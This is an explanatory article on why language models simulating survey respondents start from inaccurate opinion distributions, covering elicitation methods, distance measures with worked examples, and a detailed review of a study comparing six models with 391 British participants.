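# Why language models start with the wrong opinions when they simulate survey respondents

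## Simulated respondents, starting beliefs and how the gap is measured

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey question as a described person would. The researcher writes a short description of the person, called a persona, adds the question and records the model's answer. For example, the prompt might be: "You are a 58-year-old married woman in Ohio with a high-school diploma, and you usually vote Republican. Cities should spend more on buses. Answer with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree)." The model returns "2". The researcher then repeats the question with another persona, such as a 24-year-old Democrat in Oregon. A thousand such answers make a silicon sample, also called a synthetic sample. Researchers hope that the share of each answer in it matches what a pollster would get from a thousand real people.

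Simulated respondents are attractive partly because interviews are expensive and response rates to polls have been falling. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, also point to their use for pilot studies, for populations that interviewers struggle to reach, and for material that could harm the people who have to read and judge it. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes the pitch to political campaigns that strategists can study hundreds or even thousands of synthetic voters without talking to a single real one.

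Some of these uses simulate the effect of an argument, a rumour or a talk with the neighbours, so they have to begin with a population that already holds opinions. The starting distribution, or initial belief distribution, is the share of a real or simulated population that holds each answer before any new information or discussion arrives. In simulated populations, it is often wrong. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, tested "digital twins", personas that each copy one real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

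### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The term "silicon sample" comes from *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues published in *Political Analysis* in February 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to continue text, so they gave it a first-person backstory to continue, built from the demographic details of a real survey participant.

Argyle and colleagues started from the familiar complaint that language models absorb the prejudices of their training text. They argued that a model contains many biases rather than one, and that the right backstory can lead it to express the attitudes of a particular group. They defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which a model's patterns of ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those within real human groups.

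A model trained on the internet has an obvious handicap here, because internet users are not a fair sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the problem in two. The share of a population that gives some answer is a sum over kinds of people:

share giving the answer = Σ (share of the population that is of this kind) × (share of this kind that gives the answer)

They took their backstories from nationally representative surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies (ANES), so the first factor was correct by construction. The second factor depends only on the model. If a silicon sample with representative personas still misses the topline (the result for the whole population), the error must come from the second factor.

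In the first of three tests, GPT-3 produced four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mixture of human and GPT-3 lists. They thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The other two tests compared how demographics, attitudes and behaviour were linked in the human and GPT-3 data, and the patterns were again similar. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers of American politics could explore hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for human subjects, though they did not suggest that the model could simulate a specific individual. The word-list result is weaker evidence about shares of opinion than it seems, because a list can pass for human even if the model produces lists of that kind far too often.

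Political scientists soon put ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo through a harder test. Unlike the older GPT-3, ChatGPT has gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers teach the model to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. The part that deals with preferences and safety is often called alignment tuning.

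The researchers gave ChatGPT the age, race, income, ideology, party and other traits of 7,530 real ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. For each persona they collected thirty sets of ratings, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), of groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the Republican Party. Every average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a generous margin, and the ranking of the groups was largely the same. But the simulated ratings varied far less than the human ones, and the difference was largest for racial and religious groups.

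ChatGPT's answers matched the human data less well in regressions. A regression coefficient estimates how an answer changes with one trait, such as income, while the others stay fixed, and social scientists usually care more about these relationships than about averages. About 48% of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. Because the simulated answers varied too little, a researcher who used them to plan a survey on partisan hostility would conclude that 33 partisans were enough, but based on the human data, the survey would need nearly ten times as many. The same prompt also gave noticeably different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

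### Four ways to start in the wrong place

A plausible average can hide a good deal, so it helps to keep four errors apart.

A starting distribution can have the wrong centre, as when real people average 3 on a five-point scale and simulated people average 4. It can also have the right centre but the wrong spread, as when real people use all five answers and simulated people mostly choose the middle one. This clustering on a few answers is called concentration.

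Errors in the differences between groups are harder to spot because they can cancel out in the overall result. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a tax, but the simulation puts the figures at 90% and 10%. If the parties are the same size, overall support is 50% in both the real and the simulated population, even though the simulated one is far more divided. Pew's synthetic respondents tended to err in this direction. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulation exaggerated differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers nearly universal.

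Finally, a simulation can match the overall shares exactly and still get individuals wrong. Randomly shuffling a human sample's answers among its members leaves the topline unchanged, but the answers no longer match the people who gave them. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of shuffle as a baseline and scores individuals and subgroups separately. There is some tension between the two scores, because the safest guess about any strong Democrat is the typical Democrat's answer, but giving that answer for all of them would miss people like the strong Democrat from California in the ANES who reported voting for Trump.

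How much each error matters depends on the use. A campaign that only wants the overall percentages can tolerate errors about individuals, but a simulation in which particular people talk to particular neighbours probably cannot.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

A human population has one distribution of answers to a given question, but a model has at least three, depending on how the researcher extracts the answers.

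The method that takes the least computation uses the probabilities of the answer tokens. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researcher lists the options as A, B, C and so on and ends the prompt with "Answer:". A single query then gives the probabilities of all the letters, which the researcher rescales to add up to 100% to get a full distribution of answers.

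The letters that label the answers also influence which one a model chooses. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large demographic survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. They shuffled the options through all possible orders, or a large sample of them, and counted how often each model chose each letter. On a four-option question, a model that responds only to content should pick "A" a quarter of the time on average, because each answer is labelled "A" equally often. They call any departure from a quarter A-bias. All 43 models showed substantial A-bias, and the smaller ones tended towards giving the same letter every time. On the question about sex, reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a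 population with far too many women.

Survey researchers usually correct for order effects by varying the order and averaging the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers came out almost evenly split, whatever the question. For example, the answers were split about evenly between male and female, as real Americans are, but also between yes and no on whether the respondent had given birth in the past twelve months, which hardly any Americans have.

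Newer models have the same problem. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers with ten newer models and eight ways of eliciting a response, then reversed the order of the options or replaced their full text with letters. They measured how consistent the answers remained using Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For their largest models, kappa was 0.27 when they read the answer from the first token's probabilities and 0.74 when they made the model write out one valid option. They advise against using token probabilities at all.

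Recent models also put too much probability on a few answers, the opposite of the nearly even splits found in 2023. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured evenness by normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (everything on one answer) to 1 (all answers equally likely). On the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities from three models. The contrast with 2023 may come partly from the models, since *Speak vs. Know* tested post-trained models and the nearly even splits came from base models. It may also come partly from the averaging over orders, which itself flattens a distribution.

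The second method, emulation, has the model answer in role many times and tallies the answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, collected a hundred free-text answers per question and had another language model sort them into the survey's categories. The answering model never saw the options, so their order and labels could not affect its answers. Post-trained and base models need different prompts. A post-trained model is told to answer as a participant with a given attribute. A base model gets a fragment of an interview in which the participant has just said "I am a Democrat", and the fragment stops where the next reply should begin.

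In the third method, estimation, the researcher doesn't assign the model a role but asks it what percentage of a population chose each answer. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) illustrates the difference with a question about trust in vaccines. In one version, the model picks a single answer five times and the researcher counts the results. In the other, it gives a distribution, such as 70% "a lot", 20% "somewhat" and 5% for each of the two remaining options.

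These methods can disagree badly even when the task involves no opinion. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models to flip a biased coin and stated the bias in the prompt. The token probabilities for heads and tails did not match the stated bias, but the models came much closer when they wrote out thirty flips or stated a percentage. On real survey questions, Liu and colleagues found that the answer with the highest token probability differed from the answer with the highest stated percentage 37% of the time. Stated percentages are usually closer to the human distribution, and *BehaviorBench*, a 2026 set of behavioural-science tests, found the same for most general-purpose models. But a simulation of people who talk to each other uses individual answers, so accurate stated percentages alone do not give it accurate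 starting opinions.

### Putting a number on the gap

Take a statement that splits people evenly over a five-point scale, and a simulation that crowds towards the middle.

| Answer | Humans | Simulation | Difference (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 20% | 2% | +18 | +18 |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | −3 | +15 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | −30 | −15 |
| 4 | 20% | 23% | −3 | −18 |
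| 5, strongly agree | 20% | 2% | +18 | 0 |

Both means are exactly 3, so comparing averages would show a perfect match. But the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 0.79, and the share of people with strong views falls from 40% to 4%.

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It equals ½ Σ |h − m|, where h is the human share of each answer and m is the model's. Here the absolute differences add up to 72 points, and half of that is 36 points, or 0.36. The sum is halved because each changed answer lowers one option's share and raises another's, so it would otherwise be counted twice. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the options, so a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a move from one end of the scale to the other.

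Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the average number of scale steps that answers must move for the distributions to match. On an ordered scale, it equals the sum of the running totals in the last column, ignoring their signs, because each total is the share of answers that must cross the boundary to the next option. Here the sum is 18 + 15 + 15 + 18 = 66 points, or 0.66 steps per answer.

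Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ h × ln(h/m), is based on ratios. In the example it is about 0.68 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The two ends of the scale, where the simulation has a tenth of the people it should have, contribute 0.92, and the other three answers subtract 0.24. The measure therefore heavily penalizes a simulation that nearly omits answers real people give. If the simulation left one of them out entirely, the divergence would be infinite. Putting the simulation first and the humans second changes the result for the same table to 0.43. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, put the humans first, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the model first, so their KL figures aren't directly comparable.

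One measure is rarely enough. Suppose a second simulation splits 2/2/20/38/38. Its total variation distance from the humans is again 0.36, and its KL divergence is 0.66, almost the same as before. But this population leans heavily towards agreement, with a mean of 4.08, and its Wasserstein distance is 1.08. Wasserstein distance alone does not identify the kind of error, so the mean and standard deviation should be reported with it.

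Some researchers convert the distance into a score on which higher is better. Liu and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value (four steps on a five-point scale) and subtract the result from 1. In their tests with personas, token probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80, and stated percentages between 0.84 and 0.88. The middle-heavy simulation in the table would score 0.84, even though it loses nearly everyone who feels strongly.

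### What the distance has to beat

A simulation shouldn't have to reach a gap of zero, because even two samples of real people differ. Proma and colleagues split their 1,023 human answers into two random halves and compared them. The Wasserstein distance was 0.064 and the KL divergence 0.006. These values are the noise floor, the gap that chance alone produces. The 0.66 in the worked example would be about ten times the Wasserstein floor. That floor roughly doubles when the sample shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a small subgroup needs its own. The simulated answers add noise too. Meister and colleagues calculated that thirty draws from the true human distribution would still differ from it by a total variation distance of 0.115 on average.

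A comparison also needs a simple baseline, usually a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share and requires no model. In the tests by Meister and colleagues, the uniform guess had an average total variation distance of 0.363. Whether GPT-4 beat it depended on how the model's estimates were obtained. GPT-4 did better with stated percentages (0.229) and with a string of thirty answers (0.278), but much worse with token probabilities (0.550).

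A uniform guess can be a strong baseline, and in the worked example it would be exactly right. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after averaging over the order of the options, all their models were closer to a uniform guess than to the US census. Even GPT-4, the closest to the human data, was closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. Groups whose answers happen to be evenly spread will therefore look well represented, whatever the model absorbed in training. For example, in 2026 Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolia came second, because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options.

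## Six models and 391 British participants on three everyday debates

A starting distribution of opinions is easiest to judge when each simulated person has a real counterpart who answered the same question. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 British adults through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. The participants rated three statements on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree: that everyone should receive a universal basic income (a regular state payment with no conditions attached), that penalty shoot-outs are a good way to decide football matches, and that drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. Half, chosen at random, saw a negated version, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income".

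They then read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Some participants got two comments in favour and one against, some got the reverse, and some got three fairly neutral ones. Afterwards they rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. At the end they gave their demographic details and took a ten-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Each participant covered three topics, which gave 1,173 pairs of before and after ratings.

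Six models then simulated the participants one at a time: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each participant, the model received a persona with the person's demographics and personality scores, their familiarity with the topic, and the same wording and comments they had seen.

### Asking the model for the first opinion

In one version of the experiment, the model had to supply the initial stance itself, before any comments. All six models' distributions differed from the human one (p < 0.0001 for each). The models put too few people at "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

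Pohl and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the count for each answer with the count expected if humans and model shared one distribution. With more than a thousand answers on each side, the test picks up fairly modest gaps, so the tiny p-values rule out chance but don't measure the size of the gap. But the test also pooled the three topics, which can hide errors but not create them. A model that overstated support for basic income and understated it for shoot-outs might look right overall.

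Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found a similar narrowing in *Plausible but Not Valid*, which gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about work and organisational change. The standard deviation of an employee's answers across the items was 1.19 points for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones. This is only supporting evidence, because the human sample was small (263 people) and the figures measure variation within one person rather than between people.

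Models do not always favour moderate positions, though. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave personas value profiles from the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and unionisation. In the original profiles, 19.8% of the personas were moderate on both of the survey's main value dimensions. By the end of the conversations, that share had fallen to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6% with Gemma 4 E4B. Another language model scored the values from the dialogue, and perhaps anyone who argues a case for ten turns sounds less moderate than they would on a rating scale. Simulated people may therefore give too many neutral answers mainly when they are asked for ratings.

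Pohl and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models favour neutral answers, but they found no general trend in accuracy when they tested successive training stages of the open OLMo 3 models.

### Handing over the real opinion

In the main version of the experiment, the prompt included the participant's real initial stance, and the model only had to generate the participant's rating after the comments. Pohl and colleagues subtracted each participant's real final rating from the simulated one and averaged the 1,173 differences. The average is near zero if a model's overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

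They used a permutation test to check whether an average difference was too far from zero to be due to chance. Swapping the human and simulated ratings within a pair flips the sign of their difference, and if the ratings were interchangeable, either sign would be equally likely. The test therefore flips signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Because there were six models, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives 0.0083.

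| Model | Average difference from the human rating (scale steps) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.119 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.073 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.055 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5-Mini | +0.011 | 0.752 |

Only Llama fell below the threshold. The other five models showed no significant directional bias. Any average bias they have is small, because the p-values in the table imply that the study was large enough for an average error of about 0.08 or 0.09 of a step to be significant.

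Pohl and colleagues then combined the two tasks. Each model invented an initial stance for each participant, read the comments and gave a final rating based on that stance. All six models now failed the permutation test, with p below 0.0001.

The two versions used the same model, persona, comments and final question, and differed only in the source of the initial stance. That difference turned a pass into a failure for five of the six models, so the likely cause is the invented stance rather than the way the models handled the comments. Llama failed both versions, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. A shortage of extreme answers would not show that the centre was wrong, but this test looks only at averages, so these populations must have ended up with the wrong centre as well as the wrong spread.

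Models may have succeeded with real initial stances largely because people who have read three Reddit comments often keep the opinion they had. A program that ignored the comments and repeated each participant's initial rating would have an average error equal to the average human shift, with the sign reversed. Because the human distribution barely moved during the experiment, such a program might well have passed the bias test. A language model with only 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, did pass it. The experiment is strong evidence that a simulation needs the right starting opinions, but much weaker evidence that models can predict how people change them after reading comments.

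### What an average of zero can hide

Suppose four people give ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model predicts a 3 for each of them. The differences are +2, +1, −1 and −2, which average zero even though every prediction is wrong.

The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors without their signs, so opposite errors don't cancel. It is 1.5 steps in the toy example. In the experiment, when the models were given the real initial stances, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 steps depending on the model. An error of 0.64 could mean that about two in three answers were off by one step, or that fewer were off by more. The program that repeats the initial rating would have an error equal to the average size of the human shifts, so a model's error must be lower than that to be evidence of any skill at predicting persuasion.

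The models' errors on separate topics also partly offset each other in the combined average, so the average can understate the error in a simulated debate on a single topic, such as basic income or football.

The models did worse on the chi-squared tests than on the permutation tests. Even with the real initial stances, every model's final distribution differed from the human one at p below 0.0001. Most of the models again gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones; the exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5-Mini for "strongly disagree". After the comments, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-Mini matched only the average of the human distribution, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says they matched the distribution itself.

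The simulated people also shifted their opinions more often than the participants did, but by smaller amounts. Many participants did not shift at all, while some shifted a lot, so the size of the human shifts had a standard deviation of 0.87, significantly more than for any of the models. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models tend to update an opinion when told they may, though they did not test this. Such a simulation would be a poor guide to a campaign whose effect depends on a few people changing their minds completely.

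The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the matching simulated one using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The averages for the six models lay between −0.036 and 0.020. Participants disagreed a good deal among themselves, so one participant's ranking would probably have been a poor guide to another's as well. The models' rankings varied less, and they tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant they were simulating.

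A larger test on the same forum avoids some of this difficulty, because the people who post there publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight models play the poster and separately judge the replies in 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. Every post explains the poster's opening opinion at length, so these results are independent evidence that giving a model the right opening opinion doesn't make its response to arguments realistic.

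### Why the persona could not fill the gap

To test whether details about a person can make up for not knowing their real stance, Pohl and colleagues reran the main experiment on three models, leaving out the demographics, the personality scores, or both.

The results followed no consistent pattern. Qwen3-32B's average error rose from 0.055 steps with the full persona to 0.083 without demographics, just enough to fail the test. With neither kind of information, its error was 0.073, and it passed. GPT-5-Mini's average error was 0.011 with the full persona and −0.005 with neither kind of information. Llama failed the test in all four versions.

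All of these reruns kept the real initial stance, so they show that the persona added little once the model was given the person's opinion, but not how much it contributed when the model had to generate one. The score was also the average difference again, which could stay the same even if a persona improved the match for many individuals.

The participants' own data support the same conclusion, with a similar limitation. Pohl and colleagues fitted a regression to the size and direction of each change of opinion, using the person's initial stance, topic, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores. Initial stance, topic and familiarity had effects at least twice as large as their standard errors. Among the personal traits, only working part-time rather than full-time did, and with this many predictors chance alone would produce about one such result. Initial stance has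 an effect partly because somebody who already strongly agrees can only keep that view or agree less. The regression explains only changes of opinion, so it doesn't show whether age or personality predicts the opinion that people arrive with.

When such traits do not predict an opinion, no model could use them to infer it. Suppose 40% of people approve of penalty shoot-outs, and the figure is the same among men, women, the young, the old, introverts and everyone else. Learning that a participant is a 58-year-old introvert leaves the chance of approval at 40%. Making the personas in a silicon sample perfectly representative would therefore not improve its estimate of approval.

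A model could still produce the right starting distribution from uninformative personas. It would need another source for the 40% approval rate, and could then assign approval to a random 40% of the personas. Errors about individuals would be unavoidable. But the six models failed at the easier task of getting the overall shares right, so uninformative personas can explain only part of their error.

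A model can also introduce errors by relying on an irrelevant trait. Agreeableness predicted the simulated changes of opinion for Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and ethnicity and education did so for GPT-5.2, though none of these traits was a notable predictor among the real participants. If a model does this with starting opinions, it will produce differences between groups that don't exist.

How much a persona helps a model predict someone's opinions depends on the topic. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine small open models could predict whether 5,775 users of an online debating site would agree with a statement. Each model made predictions with no information about the user, with demographics, with the user's earlier opinions, and with both. Demographics helped clearly on politics and religion but barely on entertainment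 and sport, which presumably includes penalty shoot-outs. Earlier opinions were more useful on those topics. Even with both kinds of information, the average score rose only from 50.5 to 57.8 out of 100 (the score averages how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement, and guessing gives about 50). The "demographics" also included each user's political and religious ideology, which partly explains why they helped so much on politics and religion.

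The personas of the 391 participants apparently included neither party nor ideology, since neither is among the traits that Pohl and colleagues list. For basic income this is a serious omission. YouGov's *What do Britons think of universal basic income in 2024?* (2024) put support at 61% among Labour voters, 54% among Liberal Democrats, 31% among Reform UK voters and 21% among Conservatives. A model told that someone votes Conservative could guess "does not support it" and be right about four times in five. The earlier ChatGPT personas built from American election surveys did include party and ideology, so the British results don't show that those personas are useless.

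Vlandas, in *The political economy of individual level support for the basic income*, found across 21 European countries that younger people, people on low incomes, the unemployed and people on the left were more likely to support a basic income. The British personas included age and employment status, so they too gave a model some information for predicting views on basic income, though probably very little for predicting views on shoot-outs.

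Extra detail in a persona can make a model less likely to express an opinion it has been assigned. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographics and left only the assigned values, the share of GPT-4o personas that clearly expressed those values rose from 44% to 71%. They ran this check on only 82 personas, chosen to cover all the combinations of values evenly, so the change of sample may explain some of the rise.

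### Simulation drift

Simulations of social media usually run for many rounds. In each round, the simulated people read each other's messages, revise their opinions and write new messages. Pohl and colleagues argue that such a simulation gradually leaves the conditions under which it can be trusted, and they call this simulation drift.

The argument starts from Pohl and colleagues' finding that simulated updates resemble human ones, at least on average, only when the starting opinions are real. A simulation can use real opinions in the first round at best, because the second round starts from the opinions the model produced in the first. The distribution of those opinions is already slightly wrong, so the next update starts from a worse place and the errors build up. Even the first round is unsound in simulations that give people random opinions at the outset, which Pohl and colleagues describe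 as common practice.

An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 40% of real people hold strong views throughout a discussion, while each simulated round moves one in ten of the remaining strong opinions towards the middle. After five rounds, 24% of the simulated people would still hold strong views, and after ten rounds, 14%. The error in the first round would be only four percentage points, which a researcher might overlook, but most of the strong opinions would be gone by the tenth.

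However, the study simulated only one step, so it did not observe drift. It also tested only two kinds of starting point, real stances and wholly invented ones. The claim that accuracy gets steadily worse as opinions move away from the human starting point is therefore an inference about the untested cases in between. The errors might also level off after a few rounds, or partly cancel. Simulations that run for several rounds, such as those based on Korean surveys and on a debate about nuclear power, test the claim more directly.

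Some evidence suggests that simulated opinions don't stay where a researcher sets them. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten simulated people discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Opinions ran from −1 to 1 and began with a standard deviation of 0.47. After the discussion, the standard deviation had fallen to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. In a control where the simulated people answered the same questions every round without any discussion, it rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5, so repeated questioning alone was enough to change the spread of opinions. The groups were small and there was no human comparison, so we can't tell whether any of them moved away from what real people would have done.

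In the conversations about values, most of the error was present at the start rather than building up over later rounds. Atif and colleagues found that, with all three models, more than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values clearly in their first two conversations. Only 1.9% to 6.4% then changed position over an average of about six conversations each, under the same strict scoring. This doesn't refute simulation drift, because a population can hold steady and still be wrong, and values probably change more slowly than opinions about Ozempic.

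### How far the result reaches

The study covered only three topics, which Pohl and colleagues chose because they expected people to disagree about them but remain open to persuasion. Opinions on abortion or immigration are more closely tied to party and religion, so they may be easier for a model to guess and harder to shift with three comments. The participants matched the British population by sex, age and ethnicity, but not necessarily by education or politics, and people who sign up for online surveys may be unusual in other ways. None of this affects the comparison between each participant and the matching simulation, but it limits how far the results apply to other populations.

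The models' answers also came from similar prompts, which asked the model to play a described person and return ratings in a fixed format. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had no clear effect on accuracy in the three models Pohl and colleagues checked. The wording of the task might have mattered more. When Chen and colleagues asked their eight models to predict a poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, every model became harder to persuade.

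## Factual beliefs: claims about immigration and oil, and expected inflation

Surveys ask about facts as well as opinions. Pollsters ask whether a claim about immigration is true, or how fast prices will rise, partly because many people get the answer wrong or don't know. A language model simulating these people has to reproduce their mistakes, which may be hard if it was trained on text that repeats the right answer many times.

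The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe asks people over 50 how much they would have after two years if they put €2,000 in an account that pays 10% interest a year. The answer is €2,420, because the first year's interest also earns interest. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3 14B to simulate the answers of 1,100 real participants from France, Germany and Spain. With personas made of seven demographic facts, the model answered correctly more often than the real participants, and gave wrong answers and "don't know" less often. The total variation distance between the simulated and real answers was 0.58.

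When the persona also included about 175 of the person's other survey answers, the distance fell to 0.37. Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question, so answers to related questions could hint that the person struggles with numbers. A random forest, a standard statistical model that they trained on real answers to the same question, still did better, with a distance of 0.23.

Knowledge of the right answer can't fully explain the result on the interest question. With the same demographic personas, the distance was even larger (0.67) on a question about how often people need help reading medical instructions, which has no single correct answer. And the simulated people with fuller personas never said "don't know" when asked how much financial risk they would accept, so a model can leave out that answer even when a question doesn't test knowledge.

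### True and false statements about immigration and oil

Proma and colleagues found the noise floor by splitting in half the human answers from an experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. Each of the 341 participants rated how far they believed three statements on one of these topics, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), which gave 1,023 ratings. Two-thirds of the statements were false. Proma and colleagues gave twelve open models each participant's demographics and Big Five personality scores and asked for a rating on the same scale.

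None of the models came near that floor. Their KL divergences ranged from 0.085 to 2.57, against 0.006 for the two human halves, and their Wasserstein distances from 0.28 to 1.40 steps, against 0.064. Llama 3.3 70B matched individual participants best, with a rank correlation of 0.31 out of a possible 1. Even this may overstate how well the persona reproduces individual answers, because the correlation pools different statements. It rises if people and the model both rate one statement as more plausible than another, even if the model's ratings don't reflect differences between participants.

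The models erred in different directions. Six were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their ratings all peaked at "strongly disagree". The ratings of most of the other six peaked at the midpoint. The table shows seven of the twelve models, with a perfect fact-checker for comparison.

| Respondents | Mean (0 to 4) | Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance from people | KL divergence from people |
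|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.25 | 1.25 | | |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.21 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.06 | 1.36 | 0.35 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 1.80 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning) | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 1.45 | 1.74 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
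| Perfect fact-checker (calculated) | 1.33 | 1.89 | | |

The mean and standard deviation of Llama 3 70B's ratings are almost equal to the human ones, and a significance test on the ranks of the ratings found no difference, but its Wasserstein distance is still more than four times the floor. Larger models did not do much better than smaller ones. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest KL divergence, though on a slightly different set of ratings because it sometimes failed to answer.

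Proma and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be better at recognising false statements. If every statement came up equally often, a perfect fact-checker would rate the false two-thirds 0 and the true third 4, for a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.89. The participants averaged 2.25, slightly on the believing side of the midpoint. So a well-informed model that ignored its persona would give ratings that were too low on average, as the reasoning models did.

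OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b comes fairly close to that profile. Qwen3 4B and gpt-oss-120b fit it less well. Their means are below 1.33, so they must have rated some true statements lower than "strongly agree". The Wasserstein distance for gpt-oss-120b also equals the gap between its mean and the human mean. This is only possible if matching its answers to the human distribution requires no moves down the scale, so it chose "strongly agree" no more often than people did. A perfect fact-checker would have chosen it for a third of the statements, and the human mean and standard deviation imply that people chose it less often than that.

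The results within the Qwen3 family also fit poorly with the knowledge explanation. Larger models generally store more factual knowledge, but the 8B and 32B versions had higher means (1.88 and 1.80) than the 1.7B and 4B versions (1.53 and 0.86). A general tendency not to agree with political claims might explain this better. Alternatively, the larger models may have more knowledge but also be better at keeping it out of their answers when they play a role.

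The experiment can't show whether the models answer from their own knowledge or are merely reluctant to agree, because the published results pool true and false statements. Separating them would help a great deal, since a model that answers from its own knowledge should believe the false statements less than people do and the true ones more, while a model that is reluctant to agree should believe both less. Asking the models about the same statements without a persona would also help, by showing which ones they get right.

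The reasoning models also came from different families than the others. All the reasoning models were Qwen3 or gpt-oss, and the rest were Gemma or Llama, so differences in training data or post-training could explain the results just as easily as reasoning could. Whatever the cause, the models made these errors before they saw anyone else's rating. Once they did see one, most of them also conformed more than people did.

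### Knowing who believes false claims

A model may have learned which claims are false and what researchers have written about the people who believe them. That information could distort a simulation even when the overall share of simulated respondents who believe each claim looks right. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared simulated and human responses to misinformation in three online surveys.

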